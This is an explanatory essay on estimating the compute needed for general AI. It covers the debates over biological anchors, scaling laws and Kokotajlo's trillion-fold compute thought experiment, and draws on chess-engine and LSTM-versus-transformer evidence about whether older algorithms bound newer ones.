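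Other measurements of entropy are too imprecise to help. Researchers have estimated it by asking people to guess the next letter of a text and by compressing large text files. Liu finds that most of the results centre on about 0.8 bits per character, compared with 0.54 for the original E. Many of these results are upper limits, so they don't contradict the scaling law. But the gap between the two figures is nearly a hundred times larger than the error allowed in the worked example.

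The shape of the curve is also uncertain. An earlier scaling law, published by OpenAI researchers in 2020, has no term for irreducible loss (E), so it can't be used to separate entropy from KL divergence. *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* compares the two laws and finds that they behave similarly within a certain range but very differently far outside it.

The derivation also assumes that the statistics of a text stay the same from beginning to end, and that a long enough sample reveals everything about the language. Sempere thought this was a reasonable approximation but wondered whether it holds for papers that announce new discoveries.

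### Finding enough text

The worked example needs 3.5e15 tokens with the refitted constants. To write that many, each of the world's eight billion people would have to produce about 330,000 words, or roughly three novels. With the printed constants, each would have to write about 38 million.

In his essay, Barnett gave several reasons to expect that data won't limit AI progress. Under the scaling law, the data a developer needs grows about half as fast as compute, measured in orders of magnitude. One group of researchers estimated that low-quality internet text could sustain the growth of training sets until at least 2030, and possibly 2050. Developers could also train on images and video, reuse the same text, or have models generate more.

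These are better reasons to expect continued progress in AI than to expect near-perfect imitation of experts. The Direct Approach needs a model to match the probabilities of expert writing very closely, but text generated by a weaker model reflects that model's probabilities instead. Developers can filter out bad answers in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check them, but this teaches the model to be correct rather than to write like a person. A shortage of expert text could therefore make the Direct Approach unworkable without preventing general AI.

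### Imitation as an expensive method

Learning to be correct may also take much less compute than learning to imitate people. A model trained to imitate people uses compute to learn their quirks, digressions and spelling, none of which it needs to do research. In the comments on Barnett's essay for Epoch AI, one reader argued that the distribution was far too high because developers would switch to more efficient methods. Its most likely value was about 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4, and the reader thought 4 was more reasonable. Barnett replied that he had never meant the distribution to be his overall view, and that his own estimate was lower because he had adjusted for this.

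Liu calculated that, with a slowdown of 10, GPT-4's writing should pass as human for about 150 words. A typical 4,000-word paper is 27 times longer, which by the printed scaling law would require two billion times as much compute. At GPT-4's price, which Liu put at $10 million, the training run would cost about 200 years of world economic output. Liu concluded that the first generally capable AI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT model.

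The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. At Grok 4's cost per operation, the worked example would cost about $1.3 quadrillion, or 11 years of world output, with the printed constants, but about $6 trillion with the refitted ones. Either way, Liu's result is compatible with the bound, because a method can be far too expensive for anyone to use and still show how much compute would be enough. Whether its cost helps predict the cost of a better method is a separate dispute.

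### A trillion times more compute

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagined that in 2016 a "Compute Fairy" made every computer 12 orders of magnitude faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. DeepMind would then have trained AlphaStar with 1e35 FLOP instead of 1e23, and OpenAI would have done the same with GPT-3. He asked what researchers could have built by the end of 2020, and how likely it was that some of it would be transformative. The question was meant to capture the chance that 1e35 FLOP is enough with the methods of 2020. He described five projects:

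OmegaStar is a hypothetical version of AlphaStar with a network the size of a human brain. It would learn all 30,000 games in the Steam store, training for as long on each as AlphaStar did on StarCraft II. Kokotajlo estimated that this would take about 1e34 FLOP. The rest of the compute budget could go toward predicting text, images and video, and talking to billions of people online.

**Amp(GPT-7)** starts with a language model of 1e17 parameters, trained on 1e17 pieces of text, audio and video. Users would build a library of functions that call the model to do small jobs, such as finding the factual claims in a paragraph and searching the web to check them. Larger functions would combine these into something like an organisation staffed by copies of the model. Developers would run 50,000 of these organisations, keep the best, vary them and repeat the process 50,000 times.

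**Crystal Nights**, named after a short story, would rerun evolution in a planet-sized virtual world. Cotra's compute estimate for evolution is a million times the budget, so the developers would have to be a million times more efficient than natural selection. Kokotajlo thought they might be, because evolution is "pretty dumb".

**Skunkworks** is automated engineering. NASA had already flown antennas designed by a program that repeatedly varied its designs and tested them in simulation. In Kokotajlo's scenario, engineers could spend a million times more compute on each simulation and try 1,000 variations of a design over 1,000 generations.

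**Neuromorph** begins with a scan of a human brain. Programmers would simulate its neurons with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, fill gaps in the scan with plausible guesses, and run the result for a simulated year to see whether it learned anything. They would then adjust the simulation and try again. Running 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations would use the whole 1e35 FLOP.

Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the scenario would lead to transformative AI, which makes 1e35 FLOP a soft upper bound. His own reasoning led him to 99%, but he lowered his estimate to allow for other people's views and for problems he hadn't thought of. He read Cotra's distribution as giving about 50%, and thought this difference explained much of why he expected transformative AI sooner than she did.

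### Objections to the five projects

Some critics asked what would happen after each project succeeded. Better engineering simulations would be useful, but Kokotajlo himself wasn't sure Skunkworks would be a big deal. An aerospace engineer pointed out that simulations often lack good experimental data, for example on how fuel sloshes in zero gravity, and faster computers don't supply it. Others asked how a superhuman game player or text predictor would transform the economy. Kokotajlo thought both OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) would be able to plan and would understand their own situation.

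The arithmetic behind Amp(GPT-7) also has a problem. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the model takes 6e34 FLOP, more than half the budget. Kokotajlo's figures for the second stage work only if each call to the model involves a single token. At a more realistic 1,000 tokens per call, that stage takes 5e37 FLOP, 500 times the budget. The general idea doesn't depend on this calculation, because developers could run far fewer generations and have since used much smaller models to build agents that call tools and divide up tasks.

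Neuromorph drew the most specific criticism. One commenter calculated that simulating a worm's 302 neurons for a day, with 100 worms in each of 100 generations, would take about 3e17 FLOP and cost around $3, and argued that if the method works, somebody should already have produced a simulation as impressive as a worm. The commenter expected that the method would leave too many details of the brain unspecified, and that searching through the possibilities would use up the budget. Kokotajlo replied that the project didn't need to copy any particular animal, and that worms are probably harder to simulate per neuron than people. He thought Neuromorph was the least likely of the five to succeed, but still more likely to succeed than to fail.

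The number of projects makes the 90% estimate look safer than it is. If the projects succeeded or failed independently, a 37% chance for each would give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. But Kokotajlo acknowledged after discussions with critics that if the scaling laws broke down, Amp(GPT-7) would probably fail and OmegaStar might too. Crystal Nights needs a millionfold improvement on evolution, and Skunkworks may not produce general capability even if it works perfectly. The estimate therefore depends mostly on scaling up the kinds of network that existed in 2020.

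The scenario also gives researchers five years to experiment with the faster computers. They would probably discover better algorithms in that time, so their success wouldn't show that the methods of 2020 were enough. Kokotajlo wanted readers to set such complications aside, but it is hard to imagine researchers learning nothing new about AI with laptops a trillion times faster.

Kokotajlo's 1e35 matches the median of Barnett and Besiroglu's original distribution, but the agreement means little. Kokotajlo chose 12 orders of magnitude as the premise of a thought experiment and then estimated how likely that was to be enough. Barnett and Besiroglu's median falls to about 3e32 with the refitted constants, and moves by several more orders of magnitude if the judge is slightly better or worse at spotting a machine.

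## Whether the cost of one method bounds the cost of another

Forecasters use the compute needed to rerun evolution (1e41 FLOP), or to train a near-perfect imitator of expert prose, as an upper bound for general AI. Nobody plans to rerun evolution, and few people expect the first generally capable AI to be such an imitator, but forecasters think the method developers actually use should need no more compute. Yudkowsky criticized this inference in 2021, and several of the people who had made the estimates joined the argument that followed.

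### The cheapest method

The compute requirement is the least compute with which developers could build general AI, using any method available to them. Any available method that would succeed therefore sets an upper bound on the requirement, however different the other methods are. Similarly, if a ferry ticket across the English Channel costs £50, you need to pay at most £50 to cross, and you can know this without knowing anything about aeroplanes.

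If a £50 ticket gets you across the water, crossing costs at most £50, but other ways of crossing may cost more or not work at all. Digging your own tunnel would cost far more, and you couldn't walk across however much you spent. In the same way, if rerunning evolution would produce general capability with 1e41 FLOP, general AI requires at most 1e41 FLOP. Deep learning might still need 1e50 FLOP, or it might stall before reaching general capability.

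A forecaster might turn the bound into a date by extending the growth of today's training runs until they reach 1e41 FLOP. This would show only that a developer could switch to evolution by then, if everything else the method needs were ready. A neural network trained that year might still not be generally capable.

Cotra applied the same reasoning to her own preferred route, a very large neural network. She argued that by the time a developer can afford it, somebody will plausibly have built transformative AI by "that route or any cheaper route", a passage Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. If the route works, her probabilities should be too low, because she counted only one way of succeeding. She still treated them as central estimates, partly because other simplifications raised them. In the near term, for instance, developers might have enough compute but lack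 the datasets, testing or regulatory approval.

A total in FLOP also leaves out how long a method takes. Cotra's calculation for evolution covers 1e16 seconds of animal life, so a computer that had to finish in ten years would need to simulate each second in about 30 nanoseconds. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that brains perform 100 serial steps per second. At that rate the computer would need to run three billion serial steps per second, which is about the clock speed of an ordinary processor. Buying more chips wouldn't help, because the steps can't happen at the same time. The developer would have to find a way to shorten the animals' lives or accept a run longer than ten years.

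### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue in which he makes much the same objection in turn to Moravec, to an anonymous person on the internet who puts evolution's computation at about 1e43 operations, and to Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that an intelligent machine should use 20 watts, or that AI should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with that much power. People can see that the comparison is useless because they know that neurons use energy to pump ions across their membranes, while chips use it to switch transistors.

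Yudkowsky expects AI to differ from a brain as much in how it uses computation as in how it uses energy. He argues that comparing their operations looks better than comparing their watts only because nobody knows how a brain uses its operations or how the first general AI will. Knowing the details would show how little the two have in common. He rejects arguments that assume comparable use of resources, because they would justify comparing watts as well as FLOP. He thinks evolution's total computation is just as irrelevant, because engineers who invent new programs use computation in a completely different way from natural selection.

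Yudkowsky thinks that to forecast when general AI will arrive, you would need to know how much compute will be available, how much people will know about building AI, and how much compute they will need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph available compute, but they have no good measure of knowledge and know almost nothing about how the compute requirement depends on it. He infers only that the requirement falls over time, because people keep learning.

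The difference in power use is a good argument against using a brain figure as a best guess, and it also shows that such a figure isn't automatically an upper bound. The brain uses about 20 watts, but the Grok 4 training run used about 1,300 watts for each of its many chips, so 20 watts would have been far too low as a limit on what an AI could need. Engineers use energy much less efficiently than nature does, and they might use computation less efficiently too. That possibility is a problem for the lifetime anchor, which depends on how closely engineers can match a child's learning.

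The difference between methods is less of a problem for the evolution figure. The 1e41 FLOP is an estimate of the compute needed to simulate evolution, so the computer would be carrying out the same process, not a different one that uses the same resource. The bound can fail because the simulation leaves out something important or because evolution got lucky, but not because engineers and natural selection work differently.

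### Why Yudkowsky rejects even a soft bound

Late in the dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy asks whether its calculation at least gives a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the architecture would work at all. He suspected that if the exact GPT design were scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the time, its loss would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He also thought the first successful design might include a large component that isn't a neural network, so Cotra's figures for parameters and training examples might not apply to it.

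If he is right, Cotra's neural network wouldn't succeed, so the compute it requires doesn't give an upper bound. The point about the method that needs the least compute doesn't resolve this objection, because it applies only to methods that work.

Models have since improved far beyond GPT-4, which counts against the early plateau he described. But some of the improvement came from new kinds of training, which his guess didn't cover, so it is only a partial test of that guess. The improvement also doesn't prove that a brain-sized network would be generally capable.

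Yudkowsky expects AI sooner than Cotra does because he thinks researchers will find methods that need less compute. The imaginary Open Philanthropy also objects that if her estimate is predictably too high, it must be an upper bound, and he can't then say that the true requirement could easily be higher. He admits there is "some justice" in this and restates his view as two separate claims: that the biological calculation tells us very little about when AI will arrive, and that his own model, which doesn't depend on biology, happens to give earlier dates.

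The two claims are compatible. If an astrologer predicts that a bridge will open by 2050, you might agree because you have seen the building site, without treating the horoscope as evidence.

He concedes more about evolution. He writes that if researchers in 1960 had had an unlimited computer, the quick route to general AI that needed the least compute might have been a huge evolutionary tournament between programs, using 1e43 operations. Gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network's parameters, has since reduced the compute needed by about ten orders of magnitude, bringing it closer to that of a single brain. He expects further discoveries to reduce it further.

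Yudkowsky presents this as an argument for people who insist on using biology, not as his own reasoning. Still, it has the same form as the argument from the method that needs the least compute, with evolution as that method in 1960. He doesn't seem to deny that 1e43 operations could have been enough, but he complains that the number doesn't help predict what people will do. He prefers to imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a 1995 home computer.

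### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replies that most of this criticism mistakes Cotra's estimate for a prediction of how people will build transformative AI. She described one brute-force route and estimated when somebody could afford it, which leaves researchers decades to find something better. Used this way, the estimate is a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI is likely to take, even if nobody ever follows that route.

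Karnofsky agrees with Yudkowsky about which premise matters. He doesn't think the exact GPT architecture would be enough either, but he considers something "not too far off" a strong contender. He calls a slightly modified version of the premise tentative and probably true, while Yudkowsky calls the original tentative and probably false. Neither offers much evidence on this point, and Karnofsky remarks that most of Yudkowsky's essay is about other things.

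He answers the 20-watt argument by saying that compute has a track record that power lacks. He would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI systems had steadily improved as they used more of it, had shown insect-like abilities at about the power of an insect's brain, and had begun to recognise images and speech as they came within a few orders of magnitude of a human brain's power, and if no better measure were available. He thinks all of this is roughly true of compute. He adds that scientists have a better chance of matching the brain's software than its hardware, so they should come closer to its efficiency in operations than in watts.

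This is a fair reason to treat compute as a guide to capability, but it doesn't establish a bound, because a pattern that holds from insects up to image recognition could fail before human-level reasoning.

Karnofsky finds it hard to see how the amount of computation evolution used could be irrelevant. He accepts that 1e43 can be disputed as a median. But he argues that people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, and if so, they shouldn't need more of it.

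### Two paths through a search space

One commenter thought Karnofsky had missed the point by assuming that human researchers are following evolution's path through the space of possible designs, or a faster path to the same place. Yudkowsky disputes that assumption. Evolution and human research both search this space, but they take different paths. If those paths are very different and lead to different parts of the space, the length of one doesn't help estimate the length of the other.

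Another reader replied that the paths are connected, because AI researchers study the brain and copy some of what they find. Karnofsky answered that even when two methods differ greatly, it can be reasonable to guess that the second needs no more compute than the first. He acknowledged that the comparison is loose and convinces only people who share some of his intuitions.

There are two reasons to accept the compute evolution used as an upper bound, and this exchange mixes them up. One is that people could follow evolution's path by simulating it. This reason holds even if other paths to general AI are nothing like evolution's. A hiker who knows a five-hour route to a mountain hut knows that the quickest route takes five hours or less, even if it goes up the other side of the mountain.

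Karnofsky's reason is that human research will be at least as efficient as natural selection. The commenter is right that this comparison between the two searches needs support. Efficiency at one kind of search doesn't guarantee efficiency at another, and researchers could spend a long time exploring designs that lead nowhere.

The commenter expected Yudkowsky to accept the first reason, provided the simulation was detailed enough. But nobody knows how much detail is enough, and the commenter thought the resulting compute bound would be too large to affect a forecast.

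### Is 1e43 more informative than 1e70?

A second commenter pressed this point in an exchange under Karnofsky's reply, asking what important claim anyone could base on the 1e43 figure. Even a hypothetical computer that used the entire energy output of a star would need about a year to perform that many operations. The figure seems useless to anyone who expects general AI long before people build such a machine.

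Kokotajlo replied with a thought experiment. Suppose every country agrees to ban training runs more than ten times larger than the biggest so far, and you conclude that AI is now a very long way off. Then someone proves that a run 100 times larger than the biggest would produce human-level AI. The ban still forbids that run, but you should now expect AI sooner. If 100 times is enough, ten times might be enough too, or might become enough after another decade of research. A bound can therefore matter even if nobody reaches it, because it rules out larger requirements and so puts all the probability on requirements at or below it.

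The commenter thought the example worked only because the gap was so small. Programmers can often make an existing algorithm ten times more efficient, but almost never ten orders of magnitude more efficient. Gains of that size come from switching to a different class of algorithm, and the compute needed by the old algorithm is then no guide to the compute needed by the new one. The commenter argued that knowing brute-force evolution takes 1e43 operations is no more informative about whether some cleverer algorithm takes 1e30 than knowing brute-force evolution takes 1e70.

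Kokotajlo answered that anyone who rejects 1e43 as a soft upper bound must put substantial probability above it. They must think that a giant technology company with 1e43 operations, billions of dollars and several years would probably need a major new idea, of the kind that appears every 10 to 30 years. He found that unreasonable and thought at least 90% of the probability should be below 1e43.

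Another participant suggested a rule of thumb: spread the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between today's training runs and the bound, so that each gets about 5% if there are 20 of them and about 2.5% if there are 40. By the same rule, if people could do something with 1e43 operations but not with 1e23, there is about an even chance that 1e33 would be enough. The sceptical commenter was surprised that anyone would apply this to algorithms in general. The participant who suggested it defended it as a starting point for almost any unknown number, to adjust once better evidence comes in.

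Kokotajlo and the commenter are partly talking about forecasters with different starting beliefs. If a forecaster spreads probability evenly over each factor of ten from 1e26 to 1e80, a firm upper bound of 1e70 leaves a 9% chance that the compute requirement is below 1e30, while a bound of 1e43 leaves 24%. The commenter already expected general AI to be far easier than rerunning evolution, and so put little probability above either bound.

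The commenter's stronger claim is that the amount of compute brute force needs doesn't indicate how far below the bound the best method lies, even after the forecaster has ruled out everything above the bound. Older problems in computing offer a way to check this claim.

### Two problems with known answers

Suppose a salesman has to visit 30 cities and return home by the shortest route. A program could list every possible tour and pick the shortest, but there are 29!/2 of them, or about 4e30. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method, which Richard Bellman found independently. Among partial routes that visit the same cities and end in the same one, only the shortest matters, so the program can discard the rest. With n cities this takes roughly n² × 2^n steps, or about 1e12 for 30 cities.

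Suppose a manager has to assign 30 jobs to 30 workers, one each, and knows what each worker would charge for each job. There are 30!, or about 3e32, possible assignments. In 1955, Harold Kuhn published a fast method for finding the cheapest one, and later versions need only around n³ steps for n workers, or 27,000 for 30 workers.

The rule of thumb from the exchange can make a prediction here. A program has to read the distances or prices at least once, which sets a minimum, and the rule puts the best guess halfway between that and brute force, measured in orders of magnitude:

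| Problem | Brute force | Halfway guess | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tour of 30 cities | 4e30 | 4e16 | 1e12 |
| Tour of 60 cities | 7e79 | 4e41 | 4e21 |
| 30 workers and 30 jobs | 3e32 | 5e17 | 3e4 |

The brute-force step count is a valid upper bound in every row but a very poor best guess. The halfway guess is closer but still too high, by about 5, 20 and 13 orders of magnitude. The rows also support the commenter's claim. Brute force takes more steps for the 30 jobs than for the 30-city tour, though by less than a factor of 100, so a forecaster who knew only those counts would have thought the jobs were slightly harder. Yet the better method for the tour takes tens of millions of times as many steps as the better method for the jobs.

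The two figures are somewhat related, since going from 30 cities to 60 raises both. The choice of examples also favours the commenter, because people did find a much better method for these problems. For a well-designed cipher, nobody has found an attack much faster than trying every key, so the compute needed for brute force is an excellent guide to the compute needed for the best known attack.

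How much a brute-force estimate for the travelling salesman problem would have helped a forecaster depends on the number of cities. With 12 cities there are only about 20 million tours. A computer of 1960 that did 100,000 additions per second could have checked them all in under an hour, so a forecaster could have said confidently that machines were already fast enough, without knowing about any better method. With 30 cities, a machine doing 1e18 operations per second would need about four million years. That estimate would have been useful only to someone who thought the problem might be even harder, or that no computer could ever solve it.

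An upper bound of 1e28 FLOP for general AI would be like the 12-city problem, because it is only 20 times the compute of the Grok 4 run. The evolution figure is more like the 30-city problem. It can still change the mind of someone who doubts that any amount of computation would be enough, and that doubt is more common about general intelligence than about the travelling salesman problem. However, a rerun of evolution might not produce general intelligence, whereas listing every tour is certain to find the shortest one.

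In *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the dispute, the blogger Scott Alexander gives Go as another example. A program could in principle play by searching every possible continuation, but this would take far more compute than any computer could provide. Learning how to do something that was already possible in principle then means finding ways to do it with less compute. Alexander points out that Cotra's model includes this as algorithmic progress, which halves the compute required every two or three years.

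Yudkowsky thinks a steady discount like that can't represent a change of method. He argues that, applied to the past, the discount implies that a program using 2006 techniques could have played Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players. He doesn't believe such a program could have.

### Xu's model

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised a similar doubt, asking whether ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts, could compete with GPT-3 given enough compute. Mark Xu, another safety researcher, replied with a model in which ELIZA could not compete but compute still drives most progress.

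In the version Alexander quotes, every algorithm improves with more compute over some range, above which the returns diminish steeply. Within the fairly small range where an old algorithm still works well, a new one isn't dramatically better. New algorithms get somewhat more performance from the same compute, but their main advantage is that they keep improving over a much larger range.

According to Kosoy, this implies that researchers find the best algorithm for each level of compute soon after that much compute becomes available, so a lack of new ideas rarely holds progress back. Shulman, commenting on the same essay, said this could happen because cheaper compute lets researchers run more experiments and makes algorithms that need a lot of compute more attractive to work on.

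Suppose scores on a test rise by ten points for every tenfold increase in compute, but algorithm A stops improving at 1e20 FLOP and algorithm B at 1e25. If researchers discover B by the time they reach 1e20 FLOP, a graph of the best score against the logarithm of compute is a straight line up to 1e25. Someone who kept using A would plateau at 1e20 and could never match B's later scores, however much compute they used.

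Kosoy saw that the model could justify using biology as an upper bound. If evolution found the best algorithm for a given amount of compute, people will match it when they have the same amount, and if it found a worse one, they will match it sooner. This assumes that evolution didn't find a kind of algorithm that researchers can't discover.

It also leaves open which amount of compute to use. GPT-4's training took about 20 times the 1e24 FLOP of the lifetime anchor and didn't produce general capability. Either researchers were slower to find the right algorithm than the model allows, or the lifetime figure leaves out much of the computation behind human intelligence. Evolution's 1e41 FLOP avoids the second problem, but it is so large that quick discovery at that level has little bearing on the next few decades.

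For an upper bound, it is enough that researchers find good algorithms quickly. A forecaster who wants to extend the graph also needs it to stay smooth. Kosoy found this suspicious because it requires a single relation between compute and performance to persist across very different algorithms. The best score so far can never fall, but it could stay flat for ten orders of magnitude of compute and then jump. In the example, if nobody found a successor to B, the line would go flat at 1e25, and nobody could have predicted this from the earlier part of the graph.

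Charlie Steiner, another commenter, warned that even if software usually adapts to the hardware of the day, better software could still change the compute needed for general AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, perhaps at a time nobody could predict. A smooth curve through past algorithms would then be a poor guide, because the requirement could suddenly drop far below it.

Kosoy also didn't think the model protected Cotra's neural network estimates. If 2020 algorithms run into diminishing returns, researchers will switch to others, whose training compute may grow with model size in a completely different way. Xu suggested putting everything into a common unit by estimating how much compute transformative AI would take with 2020 algorithms, then assuming that later algorithms improve on these at a fairly predictable rate. Xu admitted that the first estimate could be as wrong as a 1950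 attempt to state the requirement in watts.

Kosoy asked what the unit could mean if 2020 algorithms would need an astronomical amount of compute. Kokotajlo answered that 1e35 FLOP would probably be enough, for the reasons in Kokotajlo's post on 12 extra orders of magnitude. Kosoy replied that the question was about what the number meant, not how big it was.

If 2020 algorithms can reach the target, the unit has a clear meaning. The compute they need is an upper bound on the requirement, and a forecaster can lower that bound as algorithms improve. If no amount of compute would let 2020 algorithms reach the target, the requirement in this unit is infinite, and dividing it by a yearly rate of improvement leaves it infinite.

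## What the limits of older algorithms say about deep learning

Kosoy's question about ELIZA leads to a more pessimistic argument. Extra compute would not have improved ELIZA, it improved classical chess programs by less and less, and it helped the language models of the early 2010s less than it helps today's. Deep learning is another way of turning compute into performance, so it may also stop improving with more compute, perhaps before it reaches general capability. In that case, as Yudkowsky argued, Cotra's neural network figures wouldn't be upper bounds.

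The argument uses past AI methods as a reference class for deep learning, so its strength depends on why those methods stopped improving. If they all stopped for the same reason, researchers should check whether that reason applies to deep learning before worrying about the record of past methods.

### Why methods stop improving

Some programs work only with features that a person chose in advance. ELIZA searched the user's message for keywords and filled in a template that its programmer had written. Each reply took a small, fixed amount of work, so a computer a trillion times faster would not have improved the replies.

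Limited memory is another cause. A program that keeps a fixed-length summary as it reads a book has to discard some information, and it can't recover that information by running for longer.

A method can also use data badly. Suppose a program predicts the next word by finding where the previous ten words occurred together in its training text and counting which words followed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 1e47 possible ten-word sequences, while Chinchilla was trained on 1.4e12 tokens. Most ten-word sequences in a new document would be missing from the program's training text, and a faster computer wouldn't add them.

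Search causes a different problem. Classical chess programs use alpha-beta search, which looks ahead through possible moves and skips those that can't change the decision. A typical position offers about 35 moves. Looking one turn further ahead multiplies the work by 35, or by about six if the program skips as much as it can. Even at the lower rate, a computer ten times faster lets the program search only 1.3 turns further. The program's performance has no ceiling short of perfect chess, which it would reach with enough compute, but each improvement multiplies the compute it needs.

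### Chess programs on old and new computers

Chess programs have improved because the software got better, computers got faster, and programmers adapted the software to faster computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that convincingly separated these effects. It would consist of two matches. In one, a new program would get less and less compute until an old program on its original hardware could match it. In the other, the old program would get more and more compute until it could match the new program on new hardware.

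In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke, who posts chess experiments online, had already run something close to the first match. The new program was Stockfish 8, one of the strongest classical chess programs. It played about 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs, and Hippke then matched each speed to computers from past years.

Chess players compare strength in Elo points, and a player who is 400 points stronger scores about ten times as much as the opponent. The chess program Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on modern hardware. With roughly 1,500 times less compute, it still played at 2,850, the level of world champion Garry Kasparov. A desktop computer from 1994 could have run it at that speed, three years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat him.

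In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Christiano used Hippke's graphs to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship. Modern software would have won that championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute Fritz used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000, so hardware mattered more by this measure. But if the goal is to match the playing strength of 2015, software looks far more important, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance."

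Chess engines gain less from each doubling of compute. According to Hippke's comments on Christiano's post, a doubling adds about 300 Elo points on a very slow computer, but only 30 after about ten doublings. Steiner's rough reading of the graphs was that a program's rating grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of its compute. If so, going from 1e12 operations to 1e24 adds only as many points as going from 1e6 to 1e12. Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8 at the same speed, so near-perfect play doesn't explain Stockfish 8's shrinking gains.

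The second match would test Christiano's claim more directly, and Hippke tried it in 2021. *Rebel 6*, a program from the 1990s, played 1,000 games on a modern computer against a current version of Stockfish and lost them all. As Hippke explains in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, this result shows that Rebel was much weaker but not by how much, so it can't be used to estimate how much extra compute Rebel would have needed to match Stockfish.

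Hippke then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, at least in fast games. Home computers became only about eight times faster at running Stockfish in those years, enough to close 30% to 50% of the gap. Nobody in these exchanges had measured the compute needed to close a 20-year gap. Christiano's claim rests on the flattening curves and on the modest amount of compute needed for the one gap Hippke closed.

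Diminishing returns are also common in fields where progress has continued. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that steady improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration took exponentially more computing power. Computing power still explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement.

The level at which performance flattens as compute grows matters to forecasters. Stockfish 8, which used alpha-beta search, had steeply diminishing returns to compute but was about 550 Elo points stronger than Kasparov. Its algorithm reached human level long before extra compute nearly stopped improving its play.

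### LSTMs and transformers

In language modelling, researchers can compare old and new methods by training both from scratch. Before 2017, the leading design was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary. The transformer, the design behind GPT-3, uses attention to draw on every earlier token in its input.

OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) compares LSTMs and transformers on the same data, with inputs of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of an input as well as the transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens, where there was more earlier text to use. We would expect this pattern if memory limited the LSTMs.

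Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the gap changes with compute. They trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They also trained an early-style transformer, without four of the improvements that researchers have made since 2017. They then fitted the best loss each design could reach with compute C:

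loss = 1.9 + A/C^α

The 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest shrinks:

| Design | A | α | Extra compute to halve the reducible part of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 1,700 times |
| Early-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 31,000 times |

An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. Most of the other changes tested, such as a different optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters), gave about the same advantage at every scale.

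The LSTMs in this experiment never stopped improving. A power law fits their results well, though the curve is less steep than the transformer's. The experiment may even overstate how well LSTMs perform, because the inputs were only 128 tokens long, too short for a weak memory to matter much.

Gundlach and colleagues project that at 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets, switching from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Their largest runs used only about 2e17 FLOP, so the projection is very sensitive to the two architectures' scaling exponents. They estimate that all the improvements they count between 2012 and 2023 increased efficiency by a factor of 3,360. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, with the curves still matching the data at 1e16 FLOP, that total would range from 485 to 35,860.

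An advantage that grows with scale is easy to miss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) treats the transformer's advantage as a single multiplier, but notes that this could be an underestimate if transformers make it easier to use more compute productively. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that improvements that depend on large-scale compute did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, so a researcher who tested them only at that size would have rejected them.

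Other recent improvements also bring larger gains as compute grows. One is the mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, one sevenfold at 1e22 FLOP and the other twentyfold at 1e20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute.

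### What held the LSTM back

Later work suggests that the LSTM's weaknesses don't apply to every network that reads token by token. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared xLSTMs with standard transformers across 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM is a redesign of the LSTM by a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors. It reached a lower loss than the transformer for the same compute, across almost five orders of magnitude of compute.

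They attribute this to the large amount of compute that attention takes. That compute grows with the square of the length of the text, while the xLSTM's grows in proportion to the length. A developer can use the compute saved for a larger model.

Time is another obstacle, as it is for a rerun of evolution. An ordinary LSTM has to finish one token before it can start the next, so thousands of processors can't divide up a long text. *ParaRNN*, by Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025), describes a way around this. The method starts with an estimate of the network's state at every token, then corrects all the estimates together. Three rounds of correction were enough, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than going token by token. The team used it to train a simplified LSTM with 7 billion parameters, which predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size.

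The LSTM's limits came from one way of storing information and one way of training, and researchers have since changed both. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude in 2017, from the LSTM's record, that recurrent networks had reached their limit.

### Kosoy's three questions

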